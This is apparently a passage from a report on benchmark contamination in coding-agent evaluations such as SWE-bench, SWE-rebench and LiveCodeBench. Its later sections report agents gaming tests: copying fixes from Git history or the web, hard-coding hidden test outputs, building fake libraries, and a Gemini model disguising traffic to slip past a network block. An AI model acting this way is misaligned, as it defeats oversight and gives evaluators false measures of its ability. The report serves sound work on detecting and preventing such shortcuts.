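To rename things without changing the files on disk, a translator replaces names in everything the agent reads and converts its commands back. Reordering and rewriting do change the files, so the researchers ran each project's tests to check that the bug was still there and nothing else had broken. For each kind of change, reviewers also compared 100 random tasks with their originals.

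The researchers tested three models on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, averaging over three altered versions of each task:

| Change | GPT 5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-v4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.6% | 46.8% | 72.8% |
| Issue text reworded | 44.6% | 46.8% | 70.8% |
| Names and paths replaced | 37.2% | 40.4% | 66.8% |
| Definitions reordered | 43.0% | 43.4% | 72.0% |
| Code rewritten | 43.4% | 44.6% | 70.0% |
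| All four | 36.2% | 35.6% | 66.8% |

Together, the four changes lowered three models' scores by 6.0 to 11.2 points. A fourth model, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, fell by 14.4 points, from 56.7% to 42.3%, but the researchers ran it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage. If lost recall caused the drops, scores should fall much further on those 300 tasks than on the other 200, but the researchers do not compare the two sets.

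Replacing the names accounted for most of the drop in scores. By itself, it lowered each model's score by 6.0 to 7.4 points, and it lowered DeepSeek's by as much as all four changes combined. Reordering and rewriting had smaller effects, but the comparison is uneven because they affected only the files or code that the gold patch changes, whereas the new names covered the whole project.

Rewording the issue made no difference to the two GPT models and lowered DeepSeek's score by two points, which is within the range of chance. Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) found much the same in *RealSWE*, when they rewrote 381 issues from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro in the casual style of real user requests. When the rewritten issues kept all the original information, none of the eight comparisons showed a significant change. Scores fell only when the issues also lacked the detail that real requests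 usually leave out, and the average drop across seven models was 6.4 points. For bug reports, leaving out what the program should do instead lowered the average score the most, by 8 points. An earlier project, *Saving SWE-bench*, also turned issues into user-style requests, but Kim and colleagues point out that it changed several properties at once, so a fall in its scores is hard to attribute to any one of them.

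Models may still have memorised the issues even though rewording them had no effect. A reworded issue still describes the same bug in the same project, and Kim and colleagues deliberately kept error messages and file paths. A model could recognise the task from any of these details.

### How much the models remembered

Before changing any code, SchrodingerRepo tested what models could recall about each task. Experts split each issue into small pieces of information and revealed them to the model over several rounds, starting with the most general. The model also had the task's ID but no access to the code. After each round, the experts checked whether its answer contained details they had not yet revealed.

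Every model showed signs of leakage on more than 65% of the tasks. On more than 18%, it gave details of the patch or the tests, such as a changed line. The 65% includes tasks where the model named only the right file or function, and Liang and colleagues' experiments showed that a model can often infer the file from a description of the bug. The 18% is stronger evidence of leakage, although a short fix can also be easy to infer once the experts have revealed enough of the issue. Running the same procedure on issues newer than the models would show how often the experts mistake a good guess for a memory.

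These figures also allow a rough check on whether recall could explain the falls in score. Suppose GPT-5.4-mini remembered the patches or tests for 18% of the tasks, and that its score of 35.6% after all four changes is what it would achieve without recall. By the earlier formula, c(q − p), recall could have added at most 0.18 × (1 − 0.356), or 11.6 points, if the model solved every task it remembered. Its score fell by 11.2 points, so recall could explain the whole fall only if the model solved about 98% of those tasks. If it solved 80% of them, recall would account for 8 points, and the other 3 would need another explanation, such as a loss of general familiarity with the projects or the added difficulty of the altered code.

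The agents' actions suggest that they did lose familiarity with the projects. With all four changes in place, DeepSeek took 100 actions per task on average, up from 46, and GPT-5.4-mini took 20, up from 11. The agents used more than 80% of the extra actions to find and examine code rather than to edit or test it.

One example is the task django-11999. Django automatically gives a model class methods such as `get_FOO_display()`, and the bug was that they overwrote a programmer's own version. In the original repository, the agent went straight to the folder `django/db/models/`, searched for the method name and found the faulty line. In the altered version, that folder was `storage_engine/object_models/` and the methods had names like `render_FOO_label()`. There, the agent listed files, searched the source and the tests, read configuration files and built a small example of the bug. It took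 217 actions instead of 37 but submitted the same patch.

In this case, knowing Django's layout saved the agent a long search, but the agent did not need to remember the fix. Such familiarity can still raise the benchmark score because the harness stops a run after 250 actions. An agent that needs 217 actions for one bug may reach the limit on another that it could have fixed with more actions.

### The control on newer tasks

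The researchers tested whether the four changes in themselves make tasks harder. They applied all four to 110 tasks from SWE-rebench, a benchmark that regularly adds new issues, using only tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model solved 19 tasks (17.27%) both with and without the changes. The researchers conclude that the changes remove familiar cues without making the tasks harder.

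The interpretation of the control depends on how added difficulty affects scores. If the changes lowered the score on every set of tasks by 11.2 points, the model would have solved only about 7 of the 110 tasks instead of 19, so the control is good evidence against that. But added difficulty may well lower scores in proportion to their size. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.4-mini lost 24% of the tasks it had been solving. The same proportional loss here would be four or five tasks. If one task in ten changed its result by chance between the two conditions, the difference would have a standard error of about three tasks. The control therefore can't rule out that added difficulty caused the whole fall on SWE-bench Verified.

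The low baseline also matters because a model that solves only 17% of a set is probably solving the easiest tasks, where the bug is simple to find under any names. The tasks that new names might make too difficult are likely to be among those it already failed. GPT-5.4-mini was also the only model in the control. DeepSeek solved far more of SWE-bench Verified, so its score would have had more room to fall, and the scores of today's leading systems would have more still. According to *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a repaired version of SWE-bench Pro, current systems resolve between 87.2% and 99.4% of its tasks.

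The number of actions is more informative than the unchanged score, because it can rise even on tasks that the model fails. The changes raised GPT-5.4-mini's average number of actions by 8% on the newer tasks and 76% on SWE-bench Verified. The amount of text it read rose by 22% and 255%, respectively. If unfamiliar names slowed the model down equally everywhere, these increases should have been similar. The researchers also report that the increases were largest in well-known, long-established projects. This is fairly strong evidence that GPT-5.4-mini benefits from knowing the repositories in SWE-bench Verified, but weaker evidence that it remembers the answers, since general knowledge of Django would produce the same pattern.

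The researchers also tested the changes on 144 questions from SWE-QA, a set of questions about how a project's code works. These covered three projects that are not in SWE-bench. GPT-5.4-mini's score fell from 70.4 to 65.7 out of 100, mostly because of the new names, while DeepSeek's fell by only half a point. Memorised SWE-bench patches can't explain GPT-5.4-mini's drop. Either it had learned these projects in training too, or the original names helped it understand the code.

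### Whether unfamiliar names make code harder to understand

Good names tell a reader what code is for, so replacing them could make a task harder for a capable programmer who has memorised nothing. Nguyen, Le and colleagues tested this in *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension* (2026) with 50 computer science students, who each read 12 short functions and predicted their output. They were right 40.5% of the time with the original variable names, 38.7% with meaningless names and 38.0% with misleading ones, but took about a minute longer when the names had changed.

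The small difference in accuracy, 1.8 points, is not very reassuring. It comes from 131 answers on the original code and 106 on the version with meaningless names, which gives it a standard error of about 6 points, so the true drop could be as large as those SchrodingerRepo produced. The average also hides opposite results for the two languages. With meaningless names, accuracy fell from 43% to 21% on JavaScript and rose from 38% to 53% on Python, though each figure rests on about 50 to 70 answers. The functions were also under 15 lines long, so the students never had to search through thousands of files, where good names probably help most.

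Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, gave the same functions to seven small language models. The best, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek, scored 63.8% with the original names, 64.2% with meaningless names and 51.8% with misleading ones. The next best showed the same pattern. The two weakest models scored about 5% whatever the names were, which illustrates how a low baseline can hide an effect.

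SchrodingerRepo's names range from near-synonyms to misleading names. `render_FOO_label` is a reasonable alternative to `get_FOO_display`, but `LedgerSuite` suggests accounting software rather than a database query. The small models' results suggest that such names could lower a model's score by several points even on code it has never seen. Meaningless names such as `class1` would avoid misleading the model, but they would also remove information that the original names provide.

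Renaming creates another problem on SWE-bench Verified because some hidden tests require a name that the issue never mentions, such as `get_annotation` in the Pylint task. In the original code, an agent might guess that name from similar ones nearby. After renaming, the nearby names no longer resemble it, and the translator converts back only the names it has already shown the agent. An agent could therefore write a correct fix with a sensible new function name and still fail the tests.

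A change can preserve what a program does and still make it much harder to work on. *RepoMirage* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) deliberately made such changes to SWE-bench Verified. It routed each import through a chain of four extra files, placed near-copies of the faulty file beside the real one, and moved constants into separate data files. The programs still worked as before, but the average score of eight models fell from 66.8% to 49.8%, and the agents opened nearly three times as many files. SchrodingerRepo also produced lower scores and more searching, but since added difficulty can have the same effect, that pattern alone is not evidence of recall.

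How researchers replace names can also decide the result. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) distinguishes consistent renaming, in which each old name gets one new name throughout, from scrambling, in which every occurrence gets its own random replacement. Scrambling destroys the links between where a program sets a value and where it uses it, so a model may do worse on scrambled code only because it lacks information it needs.

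### Mistakes that reveal recall

Some mistakes are better evidence of leakage than a fall in score because only a model that knew the original would make them. In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict the output of programs, including solutions to programming contest problems. They then changed the inputs so that the correct output was different, and counted how often a model still gave the old one. GPT-4o did this 13 times on the contest programs with their original names, 5 times when the researchers replaced the names with strings of look-alike characters, and twice with misleading names. Llama 4 Maverick did it 9, 5 and 3 times. The researchers had excluded programs with only a few possible outputs, such as true or false, so few of these matches are likely to be due to chance.

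The same experiment shows that a model can score almost as well when it no longer recalls the answers. With misleading names, GPT-4o almost stopped giving old outputs, but its accuracy on the original inputs fell only from 82.9% to 82.3%. It could evidently work out most of the answers without recalling them. Look-alike names disrupted its recall less but lowered its accuracy to 68.7%. Most of that 14-point fall must therefore have happened because the names made the task harder, presumably because long strings of near-identical characters are hard to tell apart.

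Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, found similar mistakes in a larger task. They asked models to update a program to a new version of Pydantic, a popular Python library for checking data, without seeing the program's files. Working from memory, the models usually passed 53 of the 79 tests. When the researchers renamed everything in Pydantic, 66 of 70 attempts passed only 24 tests, and always the same 24. Models can still do such a task with an unfamiliar library if they are given enough information. On four invented libraries, 299 of 300 attempts met at least 9 of the 12 requirements when the researchers put the rules and source code in the prompt, while no attempt without the files met any.

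In a further test, Mohammadi and colleagues changed only some of Pydantic's names and told the models the new ones. With five names changed, the models used the new names correctly only 30% of the time. They often used the original names instead, a mistake that a programmer who had never used Pydantic would not make. With more names changed, they increasingly mixed old and new names in the same file.

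The same kind of count would help to interpret SchrodingerRepo's results. If an agent writes `QuerySet` when its working files use only `LedgerSuite`, it must have seen the original project before. For a popular library, that is ordinary expertise rather than contamination. But if the agent also writes a helper function that first appeared in the gold patch, under the name the maintainers gave it, it has probably seen the fix.

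## Comparing tasks from before and after the training cutoff

A model cannot have trained on a task that did not exist when its developer collected the training data. Researchers can therefore test for leakage by sorting unmodified tasks by publication date and looking for a drop in a model's score at its training cutoff. The method works on closed models and needs only similar tasks from before and after the cutoff.

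A drop on its own may just mean that the newer tasks are harder. Two models with different cutoffs make it easier to tell, as in this invented example:

| Tasks published | Model A, cutoff end of December 2023 | Model B, cutoff end of June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| July–December 2023 | 60% | 64% |
| January–June 2024 | 45% | 62% |
| July–December 2024 | 43% | 47% |

Model A loses 15 points on the tasks from early 2024, the first that it cannot have seen. Model B, whose training data runs six months longer, loses only 2 points on the same tasks. If those tasks were simply harder, B's score should have fallen too. B's own large drop comes six months later, when A's score hardly changes. Subtracting the other model's fall over the same period gives an estimate of what exposure was worth:

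Model A: (60 − 45) − (64 − 62) = 13 points

Model B: (62 − 47) − (45 − 43) = 13 points

The subtraction assumes that a change in difficulty affects both models' scores equally. If the newer tasks are harder and the second model is much weaker, its score has little room to fall, so the estimate of exposure will include some of the effect of the added difficulty.

### Drops on programming-contest problems

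Contest websites suit this design because they regularly publish new, dated problems. In March 2023 the researcher Horace He reported on Twitter that GPT-4 had solved ten out of ten easy problems from before 2021 on the contest site Codeforces, and none of ten recent ones. If the two groups were equally hard for GPT-4, which nobody had checked, ten successes would all fall in the older group by chance about once in 185,000 tries.

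Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023), in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, followed this up with about 8,100 Codeforces problems. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had the same cutoff, September 2021, so the researchers could not test whether a drop in performance moved with the cutoff. Instead, they counted how often each problem's name or number appears on GitHub. A model that has memorised solutions should do better on problems that appear there more often, but only if those problems predate its cutoff.

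GPT-4 fitted this pattern. Before the cutoff, each unit increase in the logarithm of the count raised the odds of passing a test by 4.5%, and after the cutoff it did not raise them at all. The effect is small: if the logarithm is the natural one, a problem with 100 times as many mentions would have a pass rate of 55% instead of 50%. For GPT-3.5, the increase was 2.5% before the cutoff and 1.4% after. The margin of error on the second figure includes the first, so there is no good evidence of a change at the cutoff. The true margins are also wider than the published ones, because the analysis counts every test of a program as a separate trial, even though one mistake can make a program fail dozens of tests.

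The researchers also tested the models on Project Euler, a site of mathematical puzzles that people normally solve by writing a program. They asked for only the final number, not code. GPT-4 got some of the older puzzles right, which is hard to do without remembering the answer, and neither model solved any of the 70 or so puzzles from after the cutoff. However, the newer puzzles also tend to be harder.

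*LiveCodeBench* (2024) is a benchmark that records the release date of each contest problem, so users can score a model only on problems newer than its training cutoff. DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter coding model did much worse on problems released after August 2023, and GPT-4o's score dropped on problems released from November 2023, just after its cutoff. The drops were mainly on problems from LeetCode, a site of interview questions, while scores on problems from the other sites were fairly smooth from month to month. This suggests that the models had seen older LeetCode problems in training, since people copy them to GitHub in large numbers and a general lack of recent knowledge would probably have lowered scores on every site.

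The most careful analysis of these data is by Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*. They took 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems and compared two models with a baseline of models whose cutoffs fall in 2025. For each of six dates, they measured how much further the model's score fell than the baseline's, using problems from up to 160 days on either side. The extra fall, in percentage points, was:

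| Date tested | GPT-4o (cutoff October 2023) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (cutoff April 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | **9.0** | 1.7 |
| April 2024 | −5.0 | **9.5** |
| May 2024 | −4.8 | 6.9 |
| July 2024 | −5.6 | −1.4 |
| September 2024 | −0.6 | −1.9 |
| December 2024 | −2.9 | 12.8 |

Only the figures in bold, at each model's own cutoff, are statistically significant (p = 0.023 and 0.017). The windows around April and May share most of their problems, so Claude's 6.9 points in May do not indicate a separate event. Its 12.8 points in December are very imprecise because the problem set ends before the window does. The baseline models may well have trained on problems from both sides of each date, but this does not invalidate the comparison as long as their exposure did not change abruptly at that date.

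This is good evidence that both models gained from exposure, because harder contests can't explain two drops at two different dates. The estimate applies to problems published near the cutoff, so it doesn't show that either model's overall score was nine points too high. Zhang and Stadie found that the assumption needed to extend the estimate to older problems did not hold on the LiveCodeBench data.

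Another way to separate exposure from difficulty is to compare programming languages. *Perish or Flourish* (2026), a study of functional programming, reports that GPT-4o solved 52.0% of the Java tasks from before its cutoff but only 32.8% of the later ones. In Scala, its pass rate fell from 35.8% to 21.6%. The relative falls are similar, at 37% for Java and 40% for Scala. In OCaml and Haskell, which are much rarer in training data, the rate stayed low and steady. If newer tasks were simply harder, one would expect a similar relative fall in these two languages. But their scores were already low, so a fall of that size would be easy to miss.

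### What else can produce a drop, or hide one

A model's score on old tasks has two parts:

score on old tasks = honest score + leakage

A model's score on tasks from before the cutoff combines what it could solve without leakage and what leakage adds, but only the total is observable. The score on new tasks shows what the model can solve without leakage, but the old tasks may be easier or harder. Suppose a model solves 60% of old tasks and 45% of new ones. If it could have solved 60% of the old tasks without leakage, leakage adds nothing, and if it could have solved 40%, leakage adds 20 points. Zhang and Stadie prove that without outside information, such as a second model or a known cutoff, leakage could account for anything from none to all of the old score. Equal scores on old and new tasks therefore don't rule out leakage. If a model scores 50% on both but would have scored 40% on the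 old tasks without leakage, leakage adds 10 points.

A model's knowledge also tends to be better for the period just before its cutoff than for what came later, and this can look like leakage. Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models on forecasting questions about real events that were settled after the models' cutoffs, so no model could have memorised the outcomes. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier questions than on the later ones. The same could happen in code if a library renamed its functions after the cutoff. A model that had learned only the old names would do worse on new tasks even if its training data contained no answers to the old ones. Contest problems should be less affected, because they depend mainly on algorithms that do not change from year to year.

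The cutoff is often uncertain, since developers usually state a month at best. People also keep posting solutions to contest problems long after the contest, so a model will have seen few copies of the problems released just before its cutoff. This makes the drop in its scores gradual rather than sharp. If researchers infer the cutoff from the drop, they can't also use the drop as evidence of contamination.

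Later training stages can add material from after the cutoff, which raises scores on supposedly clean tasks and shrinks the drop in scores from older to newer tasks. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4's training included a small amount of data from after its cutoff. Roberts and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5's training may have included more, which could explain why their results for the two models differed.

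Leakage can also lower scores on new tasks, so the drop between old and new tasks overstates how much leakage inflated the old scores. Zhang and Stadie showed this by training two copies of a model on the same news-style documents, leaving the outcomes of events in for one copy and removing them for the other. At the artificial cutoff, the first copy's score dropped by 0.052 on their scale, about twice the true inflation of 0.024. One reason was that 83% of the leaked outcomes were "no". The first copy learned to lean towards "no", which lowered its score more on the later questions than on the earlier ones.

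On repository tasks, a new issue may come from an old project, and a model's familiarity with that project's code can raise its score, as the experiments with extra training on Django and SymPy suggest. Taking new issues from different projects removes that advantage, but then the old and new tasks differ in more than their dates. Liang and colleagues therefore used comparison groups from both the same projects and different ones in their file-naming test.

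A problem published after the cutoff may also be a close variant of one in the training data, because contest setters reuse ideas. Spiesberger and colleagues found training texts that gave away the key idea of many Codeforces problems.

### Fresh tasks from GitHub

*SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025), from the cloud computing company Nebius, automated the collection of repository tasks so that a benchmark could keep using ones newer than the models' training data. The pipeline started with about 450,000 issue-linked pull requests from more than 30,000 Python repositories. Filtering rules much like those of SWE-bench reduced these to about 153,400 candidates.

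The hard part of building SWE-bench was working out by hand how to install each project. In SWE-rebench, a language model reads files such as the README, writes up to three sets of installation instructions and corrects them from the error messages. This succeeded for at least one task in 31% of the repositories. The pipeline then runs the tests before and after applying the gold patch, as in SWE-bench. It produced 21,336 tasks from 3,468 repositories.

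The benchmark consists of 294 of these tasks. Badertdinov and colleagues run every model themselves, five times, in the same simple harness, and their leaderboard marks any result that includes issues older than the model's release. Some of their first results, as resolve rates, were:

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-rebench, January 2025 | SWE-rebench, March–April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | – | 31.1% | 26.7% |
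| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | 39.7% | 21.7% | 21.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 35.2% | 19.1% | 21.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.1% | 8.2% | 11.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 16.0% | 8.5% | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 11.3% | 8.2% | 9.3% |

Badertdinov and colleagues report that only GPT-4.1 did noticeably worse on the later tasks. Harder tasks probably don't explain the drop, since the 2024 models, released before either set of tasks existed, all did slightly better on the later set. But the drop may well be chance. The published standard errors of about one point cover only the variation between runs on the same tasks. Based on the share of tasks that each model solved at least once in five runs, the sets contained 117 and 105 tasks, so a difference between the two periods has a standard error of about five points.

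Every model in the table that ran on SWE-bench Verified scored higher there than on the fresh tasks, and the paper suggests that contamination may have inflated some of those scores. But the gap could also reflect a difference in difficulty. Human reviewers screened Verified's tasks, whereas SWE-rebench has no such screening, and its developers say that some of its tasks may be impossible to solve from the issue alone. Comparing the two DeepSeek versions is more informative because any difference in difficulty affects both. The March version was 4.5 points ahead of the December one on Verified but 0.6 points behind on the March–April tasks. Contamination would produce this pattern, but chance could too, because there were so few fresh tasks.

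SWE-rebench was still adding tasks in 2026, and SchrodingerRepo's developers used some of them as their control. AI Productivity's *SWE-rebench February Results*, a 2026 news item, reports that the top six models were within 1.3 points of each other on SWE-bench Verified but nearly six points apart on SWE-rebench. The article treats this difference as a clue to how some models earned their scores. A simpler explanation is that models chosen because they lead one benchmark will be close together on it and further apart on almost any other. A small monthly task set also widens the spread, since six points would be a difference of three tasks if the set had 50.

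SWE-bench-Live works in a similar way. According to *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025), an agent called RepoLaunch automatically sets up each project and checks the tests. Resolve rates were lower than on the older fixed benchmarks, especially for large projects and for fixes that span several files. As with SWE-rebench, the projects changed along with the dates, so the lower rates don't measure contamination. In December 2025, the survey *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025) listed SWE-bench-Live at 1,319 tasks from 93 repositories. It also lists several other automatically collected sets. The largest of these, SWE-Bench++, has 11,133 tasks in 11 languages.

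The K Prize avoids the problem of uncertain cutoffs by collecting the test after the models are final. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, announced the competition in December 2024. It offers $1 million to the first open-source system that solves more than 90% of a new version of SWE-bench (Konwinski, 2024, *konwinski prize*). Teams had to submit their complete systems by 12 March 2025, and the organisers then built the test from GitHub issues that appeared after that date. The systems could not have been trained on those issues, whatever their developers say about the training data.

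*K Prize round one closed; what's next* (Konwinski, 2025) reports that 616 teams entered. The best system scored 7.5%, far below the scores on SWE-bench, according to the news article *A new AI coding challenge just published its first results*. However, entries had to run offline on limited hardware, which Konwinski pointed out favours small, open models. The leading closed models did not take part under those conditions. To learn how much contamination had added to SWE-bench scores, someone would have to run the same 616 entries on the old tasks. Konwinski kept the $1 million offer open for later rounds, though entrants wait months in each round for enough new issues to accumulate.

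### The cost of keeping tasks new

Fresh tasks go stale whenever a developer trains a newer model. The LiveCodeBench problems that Zhang and Stadie used in August 2026 end in the first half of 2025. GPT-5.5 has a documented cutoff of December 2025, so all of those problems predate its cutoff and none are left for a before-and-after comparison. SWE-rebench's developers also publish its tasks for others to use in training agents, which makes them go stale faster. Roberts and colleagues predicted in 2023 that benchmarks would stay useful for shorter and shorter periods, and recommended releasing new tasks in regular batches.

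Replacing the tasks makes it hard to track progress. If one model scores 40% on the March tasks and its successor scores 45% on the September tasks, the successor may be better or the September tasks may be easier. A fair comparison can use only tasks newer than both models, which excludes everything before September. The organisers can also run an unchanged older model on every batch and use its score to track difficulty, a role the 2024 models incidentally filled in SWE-rebench. This works only while the developer still offers the older model and it solves enough tasks for a change in difficulty to affect its score.

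Small batches also limit precision. On 105 tasks, a score near 25% has a standard error of about four points. Halving that error would require about 420 tasks, which would take eight months to collect at the rate of the March–April set. By then, a new model might already have trained on the earliest tasks.

The last difficulty is checking the tasks for errors. Three developers reviewed each task for SWE-bench Verified, and Epoch AI still estimated that 5–10% of the tasks contain errors. SWE-rebench relies on a language model trained on those reviewers' judgements. The model agreed with the reviewers 67% of the time on whether the tests were fair, compared with 56% for always giving the more common answer. It agreed 79% of the time on whether the issue was clear, no better than always giving the more common answer. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026)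 treats exposure in training and weak tests as separate problems that need separate evidence. Using tasks from after the training cutoff addresses only exposure, so an unfair test in a new task can still make every model look less skilled than it is.

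## Answers that agents find during the test

Even if a task is newer than a model's training data, an agent may be able to look up the answer. SWE-rebench's fresh tasks come from merged pull requests, so every fix is already public when the test begins. An agent with web access can download the fix, and an agent whose copy of the repository includes later commits can read it offline. In December 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) noted that this kind of leakage can affect even tasks published after a model's release, where contamination is impossible. Researchers look for it in the files the agent received and the logs of its actions.

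### Solutions written into the task

Some bug reports include the fix, so the agent doesn't need to search for it. Song's figure of 32.67% for such cases comes from *SWE-Bench+* (2024), in which Aleithan and colleagues screened patches that had passed SWE-bench. The standard task gives the model only the issue text, so a solution in the comments helps only if the harness supplies the comments or the agent finds them.

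The figure covers only the tasks that the models solved, so it doesn't show that a third of the successes were undeserved. Suppose a model solves 200 of 1,000 tasks, and the solution appears in the text of 65 of those 200. If it also appears in 260 of the 800 failed tasks, the model solves 20% of tasks whether or not the text states the solution. If it appears in only 80 of the failed tasks, the model solves 45% of the tasks that state the solution and 16% of the rest. Part of that gap could still arise because people are more likely to suggest a fix when the bug is simple.

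Some of the human-written instructions in SWE-bench Pro gave away too much. *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, which repaired the benchmark, classed 22 of the 731 public tasks as leaking the solution. Its engineers rewrote 18 of these and discarded four. One instruction, for the email program Tutanota, told the agent which block of which function to change. The new version describes only the error that the program should raise. The engineers also rejected 26 reports of leaked solutions, more than they upheld, probably because it is hard to say when a thorough specification gives away the solution.

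### Later commits in the repository's history

Most software projects use Git, a program that stores every saved change, or commit, in a folder alongside the code. To set up a task, a benchmark's developers copy the project and return its files to their state before the fix, but the later commits remain in Git's folder. An agent that searches the full history for a function mentioned in the issue may find the gold patch in the commit that fixed the issue.

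Users reported this problem in SWE-bench in 2025, then in SWE-bench Pro later that year and again in March 2026. In CAISI's logs from SWE-bench Verified, Claude Opus 4 opened some later commits but never the one that fixed the issue it was working on. By contrast, in the March 2026 report on SWE-bench Pro, a user tested Claude Opus 4.6 on 100 tasks in a harness called mini-swe-agent, and the model exploited the Git history in 21% of them, according to Morph, which sells access to coding models. An older harness, SWE-agent, left Git's folder out of its file listings, so agents were less likely to discover it.

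The maintainers of mini-swe-agent closed the report within a week. However, the top three entries on Scale AI's public SWE-bench Pro leaderboard in September 2026 used that harness, and Morph notes that Scale had not disclosed whether those entries used the repaired version.

### Fixes on the web

CAISI originally gave agents internet access on SWE-bench Verified so that they could install the software each task needed. In two of 498 tasks, OpenAI's o3 used that access to read a newer version of the code it was supposed to fix. It either downloaded the file from GitHub or installed the latest release of the library and read its source. CAISI found no case where any of the other four models it checked did this successfully.

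Later models found answers during the test far more often. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, had an AI model review 731 SWE-bench Pro runs by Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum effort setting. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that in 57% of the runs, the agent found the merged pull request or the repaired file on the web and reproduced the fix almost word for word. In 9%, it extracted the fix from the repository's history. In 63% of the successful runs, the agent had retrieved the answer in some way.

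Agents also found the benchmark itself. One reached a mirror of SWE-bench showing the hidden tests and the gold patch. Another obtained the hidden tests and hard-coded the expected error message. The problem extends beyond coding benchmarks. According to NIST, CAISI's parent agency, Scale AI found models looking up benchmark questions online. Blocking Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks, lowered performance by about 15%.

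The test environment can also lead an agent to search for an existing fix. One task was based on a 2019 bug in jq, a tool for processing data, but the installed copy of jq was newer than the fix. The agent could not reproduce the bug, concluded that someone had already fixed it and went looking for the fix.

Jain concludes that newer, more sophisticated models look for answers during the test far more often than older ones. But when the developers of SWE-Bench Pro V2 left the network open for the newer Claude Opus 5, it contacted code-hosting sites in only 32 of 642 runs and downloaded the task's own repository in 25. The instructions may explain part of the difference, because Jain found that agents looked for answers more often when told to keep working without stopping.

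### How log review finds lookups

An agent's log records its commands and their output. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists signs that an agent may be looking for the answer, such as downloading a patch, searching the web for an issue's exact title, or searching the repository's history and version tags. Many of these actions are also normal programming. Superconductor, a company that builds custom benchmarks from its customers' code, audited 339 runs on its own codebase. In *Preventing agents from cheating on our custom SWE-Bench*, Rajendhran reports that agents used Git in every run but retrieved the merged solution in only 49. In 32 of those runs, the agent reused the solution directly, and in the other 17 it read the solution and relied on it while writing its own version. To tell these cases apart, a reviewer has to check whether the fix appeared in a command's output and what the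 agent did next.

Logs are too long for people to read in full, so CAISI uses AI reviewers to find suspicious passages, which people then check. The first reviewers flagged too much, so CAISI refined their instructions using the human verdicts and the cases where reviewer models disagreed. The reviewers became more reliable when they also had the reference solution, because without it they had trouble telling an unintended shortcut from the intended method.

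Human checks matter most when lookups are rare. If two of 498 runs contain a lookup and an AI reviewer wrongly flags 2% of the others, it will raise about ten false alarms for two real cases. At the rates Jain reports, a similar error rate would hardly change the result. Jain gives no error rate for Cursor's reviewer, but the fall in scores after Cursor blocked access to the answers supports its main finding.

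Logs can also help explain why a submission matches the gold patch exactly. The agent may have remembered the patch or looked it up, or the bug may have only one obvious repair. If the log shows the agent opening the fix before editing the file, lookup is the most likely explanation, though a capable agent might have written the same patch anyway. If the agent never opened the fix but used a distinctive name that appears neither in the issue nor in any file it read, recall is more likely. GPT-5.2's reasoning about `edit_only` is an example.

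A record of failed attempts and test results suggests that the agent worked out the repair itself. The reviewer still has to compare the solution the agent developed with the code it submitted, because Mythos Preview once built its own solution and then apparently submitted remembered code.

Blocking access to the answer rules out one of these explanations. Song deleted later history before each session, so Opus 4.6 could not have found its identical Django patches there. The patches could still have come from recall, ordinary reasoning or copying from the issue text, and a reader can't tell which from a log if the agent writes the patch immediately.

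### Removing the history and closing the network

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, saw agents use the commit history and the network to find answers in its SWE-bench Pro runs. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes replacing the history with a single commit and restoring the original for grading. Cursor does much the same, but CAIS keeps the original in a hidden folder on the same machine, where a persistent agent might still find it. Superconductor keeps the history up to the task's starting point and deletes everything later. This is closer to real work because programmers often consult old commits to learn why a line is there.

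Fixing a benchmark doesn't fix the copies that people have already downloaded. SWE-bench's maintainers removed later commits from their test environments and did more clean-up in early 2026, but Cursor was still using older copies when it ran its tests. CAIS similarly warns that the official SWE-bench Pro environments in Harbor, the software CAIS uses to run tests, may remain unpatched.

Network restrictions vary in strictness. CAIS and Superconductor block GitHub, which leaves mirrors and other sites available. Cursor allows only an approved list of sites that distribute software packages. An agent could still install a repaired release and read the fix, as o3 did, unless Cursor also blocks newer versions. SWE-Bench Pro V2 allows a connection only to the model being tested, and CAISI now runs its coding tests entirely offline.

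Closing the network led some agents to build fake versions of software libraries they could not download, and their solutions passed the tests in their own environment. SWE-Bench Pro V2 catches this by applying each patch to a clean copy of the repository before grading it. In another run, a Gemini model disguised a download request as traffic to the permitted address, but the restriction still blocked it.

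### How far scores moved

Cursor ran the same models with its usual settings and again with the history removed and the network restricted. On SWE-bench Multilingual, the results for six of them at their highest listed effort setting were:

| Model | Usual settings | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.8% | 80.5% |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% |
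| GPT-5.4 | 79.0% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.8% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% |

The restrictions cut Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 4.6 from 14.8 points to 6.0. Opus 4.6 rose from last of the six to third, while Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model, dropped from third to last. On SWE-bench Pro, Opus 4.8 fell further, from 87.1% to 73.0%, and so did Composer, from 74.7% to 54.0%, but Opus 4.6 again lost less than a point.

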